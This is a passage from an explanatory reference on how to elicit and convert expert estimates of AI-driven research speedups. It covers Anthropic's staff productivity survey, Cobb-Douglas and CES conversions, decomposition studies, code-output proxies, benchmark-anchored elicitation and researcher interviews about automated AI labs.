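These distinctions mattered in practice in April 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic explained why it thought the model was below that threshold.

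Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview raised their productivity "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". (A geometric mean is suited to averaging ratios. For example, the geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4.) Anthropic took this result seriously and said it matched the company's experience, but estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. It added that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger, which would be around 40×.

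The company did not report the survey question, a definition of productivity or the number of respondents. It did report that 18 people answered a separate survey about the model's strengths and limitations, one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the 4 meant. One straightforward reading is a serial labour speedup, meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour. He thought a speedup that large was very unlikely. He guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55, and he believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he became convinced of a serial speedup of 4, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about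 1.3 years away.

He was also sceptical that a doubling would take a speedup of 40. His own estimate was about 5, and he understood the AI Futures Model to imply about 8. He thought that either Anthropic had a very different model, which it should publish or let outsiders review, or the survey mostly recorded vague impressions. He asked the company to publish the question and how long respondents spent on it. He would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions and have thought about them than from an unbiased sample. That would reduce confusion, though people interested in AI forecasting might share the same assumptions.

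In June, Anthropic gave more detail about what may be the same survey, a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This wording should exclude some Cadillac tasks, such as a personal app. But it does not limit the answer to tasks that people would have done without AI, because a researcher on the same project can still run analyses that she would never have done by hand. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower.

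### From labour to overall progress

Even a well-defined labour speedup has to go through a model before it becomes a progress multiplier. Greenblatt's conversion, in an appendix to the Redwood Research post, starts with a Cobb-Douglas formula for algorithmic research:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

AI assistance does not supply more chips, so the second factor is 1. A labour speedup of 4 makes algorithmic research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

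Better algorithms are only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to them and the remaining third to larger training runs, which are assumed here to continue at their usual pace. If algorithmic research goes 2.15 times as fast, overall progress is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. For overall progress to double, algorithmic research has to go 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labour speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. With Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 for the labour speedup, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

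The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well. Running the same calculation with each gives very different results:

| Labour exponent | Research speedup if labour speedup is 4 | Overall progress multiplier | Labour speedup needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

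With an exponent of 0.7, a true labour speedup of 4 would already have put Anthropic past a doubling. The formula gives Anthropic's 40 only with an exponent of about 0.25. That is below Greenblatt's range, and he trusts the formula only for speedups under about 30, but it is within the 0.12 to 0.35 that METR's simple timelines model uses for labour's share. Anthropic's claim is therefore less strange than it first appears if compute matters about three times as much as labour.

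What is supposed to double also matters. In the April card, Anthropic refers both to doubling the pace of AI progress and to compressing two years of "AI R&D progress" into one. Kwa (2026), who infers Anthropic's labour speedup from the growth in its code output, applies Greenblatt's exponent to research alone, leaving out larger training runs. On that reading, doubling requires a labour speedup of only about 3.5 times.

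Another of Kwa's calculations shows why the definition has to hold computing power fixed. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast as with neither change, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two. An expert who compared the company's pace before and after would report a speedup much closer to five.

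### What Anthropic published later in 2026

Two later system cards give conclusions about overall progress but no new staff survey figures. Anthropic said in its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it combined direct estimates of productivity with data on AI use and output. It kept many of the details private for competitive reasons. It concluded that AI assistance was "well short of" producing a sustained doubling of overall progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgment.

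In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again reported no sustained doubling due to AI. Readers cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted many of the indicators from the public version of the risk report it relied on. Anthropic had also become less confident in its conclusion that the risk was low, partly because it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

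In a statement in the September card, METR, which had assessed the new model before release, said it suspected that the staff's estimates for Mythos Preview "may have been overestimated", although it had not tried to make its own estimate. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions. The figure of 4 is therefore weak evidence of a serial labour speedup of 4. It is even weaker evidence about overall progress, because Anthropic did not say in April what elasticity it had used to convert the labour speedup into overall progress.

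### A question that respondents misunderstood

Even when a question names the right quantity, people may estimate a different one. In late 2024, the AI Futures Project surveyed four researchers at frontier AI companies about the current "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance". Their answers, for the whole company, centred on about 1.15. A fuller list of responses up to March 2025 had five answers, from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. Judging by responses to other questions, at least two people had not understood the difference between a labour speedup and overall progress.

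The group's published figure for December 2024 was 1.05. The group gave weight to its own views and thought that respondents tended not to lower their answers enough to account for limited compute. Its baseline also included AI from 2023, whereas survey respondents were asked to compare with AI from no later than 2022.

Greenblatt's exponents indicate roughly how much the confusion alone could matter. If the median respondent had mistakenly reported a labour speedup of 1.2, the multiplier on algorithmic progress would be about 1.11 with an exponent of 0.55 and 1.06 with an exponent of 0.3. Correcting the answers therefore requires a value for the exponent, another parameter that nobody has observed. The group said it would have adjusted less if the survey had asked people to explain how they got from labour to progress.

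The AI Futures Project preferred a recent baseline because people find it easier to imagine conditions close to today's. Anthropic asked for a comparison with no AI at all, which is simpler to state, but recent hires may never have done the job without it.

### A question closer to the clairvoyant's standard

The imaginary experiment with two copies of one laboratory can settle most of these ambiguities. A question for someone who works at an AI company might read:

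> Imagine two identical copies of your company on 1 January 2027, with the same staff and the same computing power for experiments and training. For six months, copy A uses AI assistance as your company does today. Nobody in copy B may use a language model for coding, writing, analysis or advice, though staff may still train and test models. Instead, everyone in copy B thinks, talks and works X times as fast as normal, without tiring, and has had time to get used to it. Each copy chooses its own projects. At the end, an auditor measures the least compute each copy needs to train a model that scores as well on a fixed set of tests as the company's best model from 1 January. For what value of X would the two copies get the same result?

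Because each copy chooses its own projects, the answer reflects value and not time saved on current work. The speedup applies to everything the existing staff do, so experts can't answer about headcount or coding alone. The auditor's test replaces "progress" with something a clairvoyant could look up in the experiment's outcome. It leaves out progress that the tests fail to measure and projects that take longer than six months. A longer experiment would include more of those projects, but copy B would drift further from anything the expert has seen.

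The expert can give a median and quartiles for X, then answer a second question about the same experiment with copy B working at normal speed. If the compute needed halves twice in six months in copy B and three times in copy A, algorithmic research is going 1.5 times as fast in copy A. The modeller can then account for larger training runs to get the overall progress multiplier.

Asking both questions also helps catch the confusion in the AI Futures Project's survey. If an expert gives a labour speedup of 2 and a research speedup of 1.5, those answers imply a labour exponent of about 0.6, which the modeller can compare with other estimates. An expert who answers 2 to both either thinks a shortage of compute does not slow research at all or has not noticed that the questions differ, and the interviewer can ask which.

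## Replacing an abstract quantity with questions about things experts have seen

The question about two copies of a laboratory is clear, but nobody has worked in copy B, so a researcher has to imagine colleagues who never tire and think several times as fast. She probably knows more about things she has experienced, such as how many hours a week she used to spend writing code, or how her team coped when half its chips were unavailable. A modeller can ask about those things and calculate the parameter from her answers. But the calculation needs its own assumptions, and bad ones can make the result worse than a direct guess.

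### Breaking an estimate into parts

The simplest version of this idea is decomposition, in which people estimate several factors and an analyst multiplies them. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested it on 151 students in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). They asked some students directly how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. They asked the others what percentage of people smoked, how much each smoker smoked, how many cigarettes there are in a pound of tobacco, and so on.

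To score an answer, they divided the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller, so if the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5. One group of 50 students had these median scores:

| Quantity | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US families | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 10.2 | 7.0 |
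| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent in to a radio contest | 831 | 148 |

Across all three groups of students, decomposition did worse than direct estimation in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most where people knew least. It also prevented many of the worst errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

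Later work suggested that decomposition can also make estimates less accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that it works mainly for very large numbers that people have no feel for. They reanalysed an earlier study and found that decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3 on six such problems. On five problems with smaller answers that people broadly agreed about, such as the number of marriages, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

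Their own experiment, with 280 people, had similar results. For the number of car accidents in a year, decomposition reduced the average error from a factor of 93 to 1.9. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, it increased the error from a factor of 5 to 47. The true figure was 2,800, but decomposition made people start by estimating the population of the whole country, which they typically got wrong by a factor of two.

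MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend first checking whether people agree more about the parts than about the whole. If they don't, a direct estimate is better. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also recommends decomposition for highly uncertain quantities, including those in unfamiliar units.

By this standard, some parameters in AI models are much better candidates for decomposition than others. The extra compute needed for full automation resembles the tobacco problem, since Davidson's plausible range for it spanned a factor of 10 million. The present speedup from AI is more like the number of marriages, since estimates run from about 1 to 4. Decomposing it is worthwhile only if researchers know the parts better than the whole.

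None of these experiments tested the effect of using a formula that might be wrong. The number of smokers times the tobacco per smoker equals the tobacco smoked by definition, but a formula for research output may be wrong, in which case even perfect estimates of its parts will give the wrong answer.

Experts can also decompose probabilities. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that spending on training keeps growing, a 70% chance of some milestone by 2030 if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* compared this method with direct answers to 32 general knowledge questions. Business students' decomposed answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

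### How the errors combine

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived the random error in a decomposed probability from the properties of the judgments that go into it. For factors that an analyst multiplies, the arithmetic is short. Let the log error be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the truth. A log error of 0.5 means that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 1.65. If n factors each have a log error of s, and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, then

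combined log error = s × √(n + n(n−1)r)

Suppose that an expert who guesses some speedup directly has a log error of 1.5, but could estimate each of three factors with a log error of 0.5:

| Correlation between errors | Combined log error | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Decomposition is much better than the direct guess if the errors are independent, but barely better if their correlation is 0.8. It also requires the expert to answer three questions instead of one.

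The errors in an expert's estimates could easily be highly correlated. An engineer who is enthusiastic about AI may overestimate how much of her work it helps with, how much faster it makes that work, and how much of the time saved goes into useful research. MacGregor and Armstrong give the simplest case, in which two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high.

One remedy is to ask different experts about different factors, though this does little if they all share the same enthusiasm. A better remedy is to measure whatever can be measured. For example, if a company can count the staff who write code, there is no need to ask one of its engineers to estimate their share.

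Each additional factor adds error, even when the errors are independent. With nine factors, each with a log error of 0.5, the combined log error is back to 1.5. Splitting a question further helps only if the smaller questions are easy enough to offset the added error.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had to decide how finely to divide AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of what AI systems can do. But a list of specific steps will leave out some of the ways an attack could succeed, which an expert judging the whole attack might allow for without naming them. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the steps, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack any of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a question when choosing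 the pieces would introduce more error than leaving it whole. This usually happens when there are data on how often a step succeeds but not on why.

### Questions about changed inputs

Exponents need a different approach, because no sum of familiar parts adds up to an exponent. An expert can instead say what would happen if an input changed. A modeller might ask, "How much slower would your team's progress have been with half the compute?" Suppose the answer is that the team would have gone at 75% of its actual pace. In the Cobb-Douglas formula from the start of this reference, halving compute while labour stays the same multiplies output by 0.5^(1−a). So

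0.5^(1−a) = 0.75

1−a = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.42

The exponent on compute is about 0.42, which leaves about 0.58 for labour, close to the 0.55 that Greenblatt used. The lower labour shares in METR's simple timelines model imply that a team with half the compute would work at 54% to 64% of its actual pace. Few researchers have an opinion about whether an exponent is 0.55 or 0.25, but someone who has run a team through a chip shortage may well have one about whether the team lost a quarter of its progress or nearly half.

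The wording has to be exact. "25% slower" could also mean that the same work would take 25% longer, which would be 80% of the original pace and give an exponent of 0.32. If the form asks how much less progress there would have been and the expert writes 75 to mean that 75% would remain, the modeller will calculate an exponent of 2.

The expert also needs to know how much warning the team would have had. A team that loses half its chips overnight has to abandon experiments halfway through. If it had known a year ahead, it could have planned cheaper experiments and lost less. A modeller who wants to know how a laboratory would respond to a lasting shortage should ask about the second case, even though the first is probably easier to remember. A usable version might be:

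> Think about your team's work over the last six months. Suppose your team had had half as much compute for experiments throughout, with the same people and AI tools, and had known this before it made its plans. What percentage of its actual progress would it have made?

One answer is enough for a Cobb-Douglas formula but not for a CES function, which has a second unknown in the elasticity of substitution. The table takes three values of ρ from the first section and adjusts the weight on compute so that half the compute always gives 75% of the pace:

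| ρ | Half the compute | A quarter | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 75% | 56% | 133% | 260% |
| −0.5 | 75% | 53% | 126% | 180% |
| −2 | 75% | 45% | 111% | 116% |

Asking about twice the compute as well would help to rule out ρ = −2. An expert who thinks her team would lose a quarter of its progress with half the chips, but gain only a tenth with double, is describing a team that has about as much compute as its people can use. We can't realistically expect anyone to distinguish 133% from 126% from memory, and the cases that differ most are furthest from anything the team has experienced.

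### What AI researchers said about halved inputs

Surveys have asked AI researchers questions of this kind for a decade. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers to imagine that the previous ten years had gone differently, and to say how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been. Each person answered three of five questions:

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress | Answers |
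|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Cost of computing hardware fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The first row converts easily. A loss of 30% leaves 70%, and ln 0.7 / ln 0.5 gives an exponent of about 0.51 for researcher effort. The second row is harder to convert because the question halved the fall in cost on a log scale, not the amount of computing. By the end of the decade, a given budget would have bought a quarter as much computing as it really did. The exponent is 0.5 if a modeller treats the whole decade as having had a quarter of the computing, and 1 if they treat it as having had half. The right value depends on when the cost fell and on what respondents meant by progress, a term the survey left them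 to interpret.

The funding question overlaps with the others, since money pays for researchers, computers and data. Progress in algorithms is partly a result of research, so it isn't an input in the same sense as staff or chips.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023, in a survey that 2,778 researchers answered at least in part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that they again expected the change in computing costs to matter most. They expected researcher effort and progress in algorithms to matter least, although algorithms had tied for first place in 2016. Answers to every question varied widely, and suspiciously many were 0% or 100%, which suggested that some people had misunderstood. Taken literally, 0% means that an input has no effect, and 100% implies an infinite exponent.

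*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked about more computing instead of less, and 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing resources to raise the rate of AI progress by 100% or more. Anyone who gave a finite figure was implicitly rejecting Cobb-Douglas, which puts no ceiling on the gain from more computing.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The respondents were describing research that people did with little help from AI, and nobody has seen a whole field go through a decade with half its researchers. The two questions also measure different things, even if everyone answers them perfectly. If the easiest discoveries come first, a smaller field would still have made most of them, so its loss over ten years would be smaller than a single team's loss over six months.

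### From merged code to research output

A laboratory's records can sometimes replace part of the expert judgment. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. In July, Kwa used this figure to estimate the serial labour speedup of the company's researchers, counting only the help they get with coding.

Suppose that researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and that AI gives no help with the rest of their work. If code and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the speedup is the increase in code output raised to the power of coding's share of time:

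speedup = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Kwa's more general version allows any elasticity of substitution, σ, between code and other work. With g for the factor by which AI speeds up coding, M for the increase in code output, U for the researcher's overall speedup and β for the share of time that went on coding before AI,

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

The first equation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. The second gives the amount of code they then write. Here are the results when β is one half, with a last column for a modeller who knew only that coding had become eight times as fast:

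| Elasticity | Coding speed implied by 8× output | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup from 8× output | Speedup from 8× coding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 12.5× | 32% | 2.80 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 5.7× | 70% | 2.86 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 | 4.5 |

Knowing how much more code researchers produce narrows the speedup to between 2.75 and 2.91, while knowing only how much faster they code leaves it anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5. Output is more informative because it also reflects what people did with the time they saved. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers move most of their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need coding to be 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time. At an elasticity of 2, they move into coding,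 so a much smaller gain in speed produces the same output.

This agreement is partly luck. The elasticity has almost no effect when output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If output rose thirtyfold, the same equations would give speedups from 3.5 to 8.5 over the same range of elasticities. Output would still be the better proxy, because a thirtyfold increase in coding speed gives a wider range of speedups, from 2.9 to 15.5.

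The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, though he is very uncertain about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of 30% gives a speedup of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. The share is a good thing to ask an expert about, at least one who did the job before AI, because she only has to recall how she used to spend her week.

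How a researcher divides her time now is also informative. If researchers at Anthropic now spend about a third of their time on code, the elasticity is about 0.7. An elasticity of 0.3 would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and to take up only 3.5% of their time, which Kwa considers implausible. If code and other work had to rise in fixed proportion, output could not even have tripled. Two questions about working hours and a count of merged code can therefore replace a direct question about the elasticity, which few researchers could answer.

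### Whether the extra code is worth anything

The calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as equivalent to one written in 2023. Kwa discusses three reasons why it might not be.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Dividing by the central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to about 4.4, and the speedup to around 2. Kwa argues that a much larger correction is unlikely because of the timing. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models don't write much wordier code than the ones they replaced, so most of that later growth has to come from something else. He admits that busy researchers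 who no longer read the code might let it become bloated.

Some of the code may also be barely useful. People at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. These tasks resemble the Cadillac tasks described earlier. Kwa's model partly allows for them, because each extra line is worth less when code is plentiful. He also argues that if AI makes someone 25 times as fast at such a task, and she chooses it over writing important code by hand, each line must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as a line of the handwritten code.

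The third objection is that this argument assumes she chooses sensibly. People may code with AI because it is fun or because company policy encourages it, and they can be wrong about whether it saves them time. Kwa thinks that experience with the tools makes that last problem less serious at Anthropic, but he accepts that people may now spend more time on code because they enjoy it, and he expects such distortions to grow as AI speeds up coding further. This is the weakest point in the inference. Output is a better proxy than speed because it reflects people's choices, so poor choices make it less reliable.

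AI could also help much more with some kinds of code than with others. In a version of the model where it helps less with high-stakes code, the speedup is between 2.3 and 2.7. But help with reading, writing and planning would raise the total. If AI made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding help alone is about 2.5, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

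That is well below the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported, and well above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. Greenblatt's figure would fit the Cobb-Douglas formula if the real increase in useful code were only 2.4-fold, or if coding had taken up about a fifth of researchers' time. Anthropic could check both possibilities against its own records.

### Benchmark tasks as yardsticks

Some parameters depend on how capable an AI system is, and "capable" means different things to different experts. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, can give them a common scale. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* for one step in a model of cybercrime, estimating the probability that a criminal group succeeds in developing and deploying malware against a large company.

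They took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 security exercises in which the solver has to break into software or analyse an attack. Each task's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, and the five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the probability that the group would succeed with help from an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Professional forecasters had already estimated the probability without AI at 25%, and the experts received this figure as a starting point.

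The experts' estimates were between 30% and 35% with the models of late 2024, and rose to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues dropped two of them for misreading what they were asked.

The experts had discussed their answers in two groups, and the wide range at the top came mostly from a disagreement between those groups. For the fourth task, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in one group, while both estimates in the other were 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve hard problems. The second thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems, so a model's success at isolated exercises is weak evidence that it would help with the real work. Murray and colleagues call this the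 inference gap, the distance between what a test measures and what people want to know. A trial that compared people doing realistic work with and without AI would close the gap, but more exercises of the same kind would not.

Discussion within each group probably also made its members' errors more alike. With only two groups, the panel was in some ways closer to two independent opinions than to five.

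The experts also wanted to know what "can solve" meant, since a model might solve a task every time or only once in many attempts. In their later methodology, Murray and colleagues specify that the model solves the task, and easier ones, more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at anything harder. They also ask experts to consider what else such a model could probably do, instead of judging only the skills that the task requires. This makes the task a more useful measure, but experts have to imagine more of the model's abilities.

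Modellers of AI research could use the same method. They might ask a researcher to suppose that the longest software task an AI can complete nine times out of ten would take a skilled person a week. They could then ask how many times faster her team would have to work without AI to do as well as it would with that system. Repeating the question for a day, a month and a year would show how the speedup depends on the time horizon. For horizons that AI has already reached, she could answer by remembering what her team did with those systems, but for longer ones she would have to imagine how the work would change.

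## Asking about working conditions that have never existed

A researcher who has worked with AI that can finish a one-day task can make a reasonable guess about AI that can finish a one-week task. But models of AI progress also require an estimate of how fast research would go once AI did all of it, and to give one she has to imagine a company where no human does her job any more.

### Thirty copies of every colleague

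Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked about such a scenario. In the scenario, computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its recent rate, but 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that employee's abilities and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. The copies run on extra chips, so they don't reduce the computing power available for experiments.

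The interviewers began with something the researchers could remember, a project of at least a month that they had worked on. They asked how long it would have taken in the imagined company, and what would have stopped it going faster still. Then they moved on to the whole field. They asked how long the company would need to make as much progress as AI would normally make in 3, 10 and 30 years, though not everyone answered for those exact periods. Dividing the normal time by the time in the scenario gives a multiplier:

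| Researcher | Speedup of past project | Progress in the scenario | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 |
| | | 10 in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| | | 30 in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps 35 or more | 60 in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 in 0.3 | 10 |
| | | 10 in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 in 1 | 3 |
| | | 10 in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

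Forethought summarises this as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, and says the researchers stressed their uncertainty. Researcher 1's figure for three years is below that range.

These multipliers apply to overall progress, and the scenario does not speed up the growth in training runs. Algorithmic research would therefore have to go about 30 times as fast to reach a multiplier of 20, by Greenblatt's conversion.

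Starting with a past project gives people something concrete to think about, but it can make their estimates of the gain too low or too high. A company with 900 times the labour would not repeat an old project. It would choose work that suits abundant labour, so it could gain more than an estimate based on the old project would show. Someone who imagines her own project speeding up may also forget that every other team would want the same chips. One of the five said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

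### Multipliers that change with the period

Researcher 1's multiplier doubles as the period gets longer, while researcher 4's falls by about two thirds. They may have been making up numbers, or the pace may really change, since each multiplier is an average over the period. Researcher 4's answers imply that the company makes three years' progress in under four months, then takes about three years to make the next seven years' progress, a little over twice the normal pace.

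A very simple model gives almost the same figures. Suppose that each year's worth of progress takes 50% more research effort than the one before, because people make the easy discoveries first. Suppose also that effort normally grows by 50% a year, which is just enough to keep progress steady. Now multiply effort by 18 on the first day and let it grow at its usual rate from there. If s is the amount of progress in normal years, and t is the time it takes in the scenario, then

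1.5^s − 1 = 18 × (1.5^t − 1)

Three years' progress takes 0.31 years and ten years' progress takes 3.5, so the multipliers are about 10 and 3. Thirty years' progress would take almost 23 years, a multiplier of 1.3. The model has two adjustable numbers and two answers to match, so the good fit is no evidence that it is right. The fit does show that researcher 4's answers may have been consistent with each other.

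A rising multiplier needs feedback, most obviously that better AI makes better researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) model this with a parameter r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three subfields of AI. At those values, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. However, the limited data suggest there would be no intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do.

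Interviewees gave reasons for both patterns. One expected the company to use up the readily available advances and then face diminishing returns without more compute. Another expected a paradigm shift within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and thought abundant labour would speed up the exploratory work.

Researcher 5's answers can't all be literally true. If three years' progress takes a year and ten years' progress also takes a year, the last seven years' worth takes no time. Rounding to whole years may explain this, but it matters a great deal here, because an answer of two years instead of one halves the multiplier.

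The mismatch between the researchers' overall answers and their estimates of the parts is bigger. The interviewers also asked about the gains from running experiments without bugs, designing them better, running them at smaller scales, and allocating people and chips better. Researcher 3 put these gains at 2 to 5, 2 to 4, 10, and 10 to 100 times, which multiply to at least 400. Researcher 5 put each gain between 5% and 20%, for a combined multiplier of about 1.4 or 1.5, well below that researcher's lowest overall multiplier.

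The products shouldn't be expected to match exactly, because the gains overlap, most apply only to the experimental part of a project, and the list leaves out faster coding. But a researcher who saw 400 next to 20 would probably have wanted to change something, and the interview script did not include that comparison. A modeller who repeats the interviews could easily add it.

### Why experience rules out so little

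Researchers 1 and 3 could have had identical careers and still have given answers as far apart as 1.5 and 20. To see why, take a laboratory where labour and compute have equal weight in the production function, and set its present output to 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with half the compute | Output with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.71 | 30 |
| 0.87 | 0.70 | 13 |
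| 0.8 | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| 0.67 | 0.69 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

Losing half their chips is about the most extreme change most researchers will have experienced, and few could say afterwards whether their team kept 71% or 67% of its pace. Yet that small difference separates the top row, where the imagined company goes 30 times as fast, from the bottom row, where it goes twice as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can make this laboratory exactly twice as fast at most, so the interviewers would have got about the same answer by asking about unlimited labour.

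The weights are uncertain too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's formula, which would give a factor of 42 for 900 times the labour, though such a large increase is outside the range for which Greenblatt trusts the formula. The lower labour shares in METR's simple timelines model would give factors of 2.3 to 11.

Thirty copies working 30 times as fast may also not amount to 900 times the labour. One interviewee pointed out that engineers make work for each other, for instance by reviewing each other's code, so a project can slow down as more of them join. If 30 copies of a colleague are worth only one colleague working √30 (about 5.5) times as fast, the company has the equivalent of 164 times the labour. The top row of the table then falls from 30 to 13, while the bottom row hardly changes.

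Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, arguing that speedups from automation could be substantial because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This case is much easier to imagine, since small laboratories exist, but it does not help to choose between the rows. With a tenth of the labour, output falls to 0.32 in the Cobb-Douglas case and to 0.18 when the elasticity is 0.5. The lower elasticity gives a larger loss from removing researchers but a smaller gain from adding them, so being sure that progress would collapse without them is no reason to expect a large gain from having more.

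### Acting out two days with better AI

METR tried a less extreme scenario, and had people act it out instead of answering questions about it. In an exercise that Kwa ran and wrote up in March 2026, three METR researchers spent two hours playing themselves. They kept their real priorities but imagined having AI systems with a time horizon of about 200 hours, which METR expected to see in 12 to 18 months. Everyone else in the game's world had only the AI of February 2026, with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

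Each turn lasted 15 minutes and stood for half a working day. The players held a five-minute meeting, then spent ten minutes filling in a spreadsheet with what they and their AI agents did each hour. On work that was easy to check, the AI succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person 200 hours, and 80% of the time at 40-hour tasks. Kwa, who acted as gamemaster, decided how well the AI had done on work that was harder to check.

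The players got through two simulated days. Most of them estimated that they had worked 3 to 5 times as fast as they could with the AI of February 2026, meaning that they had done one or two weeks' work. Kwa converted the lower figure into an exponent. Since 200 hours is about 17 times 12 hours,

17^x = 3

x = ln 3 / ln 17 ≈ 0.39

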